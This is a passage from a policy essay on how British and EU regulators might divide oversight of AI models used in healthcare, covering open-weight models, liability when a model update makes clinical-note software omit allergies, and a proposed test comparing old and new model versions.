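Some products are hard to assign to either a model regulator or a sector regulator. For example, people ask chatbots about chest pain, but the developer supplies both the model and the service and may say the chatbot has no medical purpose. The 2026 amendments made the AI Office responsible for many such systems, which avoids a dispute between authorities but leaves generalists to oversee medical questions. A better rule would have the medical regulator set the standard for medical answers and the model regulator enforce it against the developer.

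Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are even harder to control. The Commons committee warns that Chinese companies are releasing more and more of them and that nobody can easily control them afterwards. A developer can't recall copies that others have downloaded. Other people can also remove the safety training with little computing power, and under Commission guidelines someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only after using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. The central regulator therefore has to act before release, if it can enforce its rules against the developer at all. After release, sector rules may be the only ones that still work, because British law applies to a hospital in Leeds wherever its model came from.

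### If a model's fault harms a patient

Suppose a hospital uses software that writes up doctors' consultations, and the software firm built it on an American company's model. The American company updates the model in March. Afterwards the software leaves an allergy out of about one note in 500, and a patient who is allergic to penicillin receives it.

In Britain the patient would normally claim against the hospital, which owed her a duty of care. The hospital could try to recover the money from the software firm under their contract, and the firm could seek it in turn from the developer, whose standard terms probably limit what it will pay. If the software counts as a medical device, the MHRA can order it off the market. No British regulator has a clear power to make the developer correct the model.

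Under the new product liability rules, the EU patient will soon also be able to claim from the software firm without proving that it was careless, and possibly from the developer as the maker of a defective component. The software firm can complain to the AI Office if it thinks the developer broke the Act, but leaving out allergies is not in itself a breach. The developer might have broken its duty to keep customers informed about the model's limits, and the systemic-risk rules might apply if the fault were dangerous and widespread enough. Otherwise, the developer could have complied with every rule for general-purpose models.

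So the split needs a rule for deciding where a fault began. Investigators could run the same 10,000 recorded consultations through the software with the old model and then with the new one. If the old model omitted 2 allergies and the new one omitted 20, the update is the likely cause. If both omitted 20, the software firm should have found the problem before it sold the product. This test works only if the developer has kept the old model, so a statute should require developers to keep earlier versions for a few years. It should also require them to warn customers before an update.

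The software firm should still answer to the medical regulator in both cases, because it chose the model and knows that allergies matter. The developer should answer to the model regulator for the warning, the records and the correction. The medical regulator would need a right to refer the fault to the model regulator, with a deadline measured in days, because other hospitals may be using the same model.

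The patient should be able to claim compensation from the hospital or the software firm without first finding out which company caused the fault. The hospital or software firm can then argue with the developer about who pays. The patient shouldn't have to depend on the developer alone, because a supplier may be unable to pay. Takata, for example, sold defective airbags to many car makers, which had to recall tens of millions of vehicles, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2017 with claims against it still outstanding.
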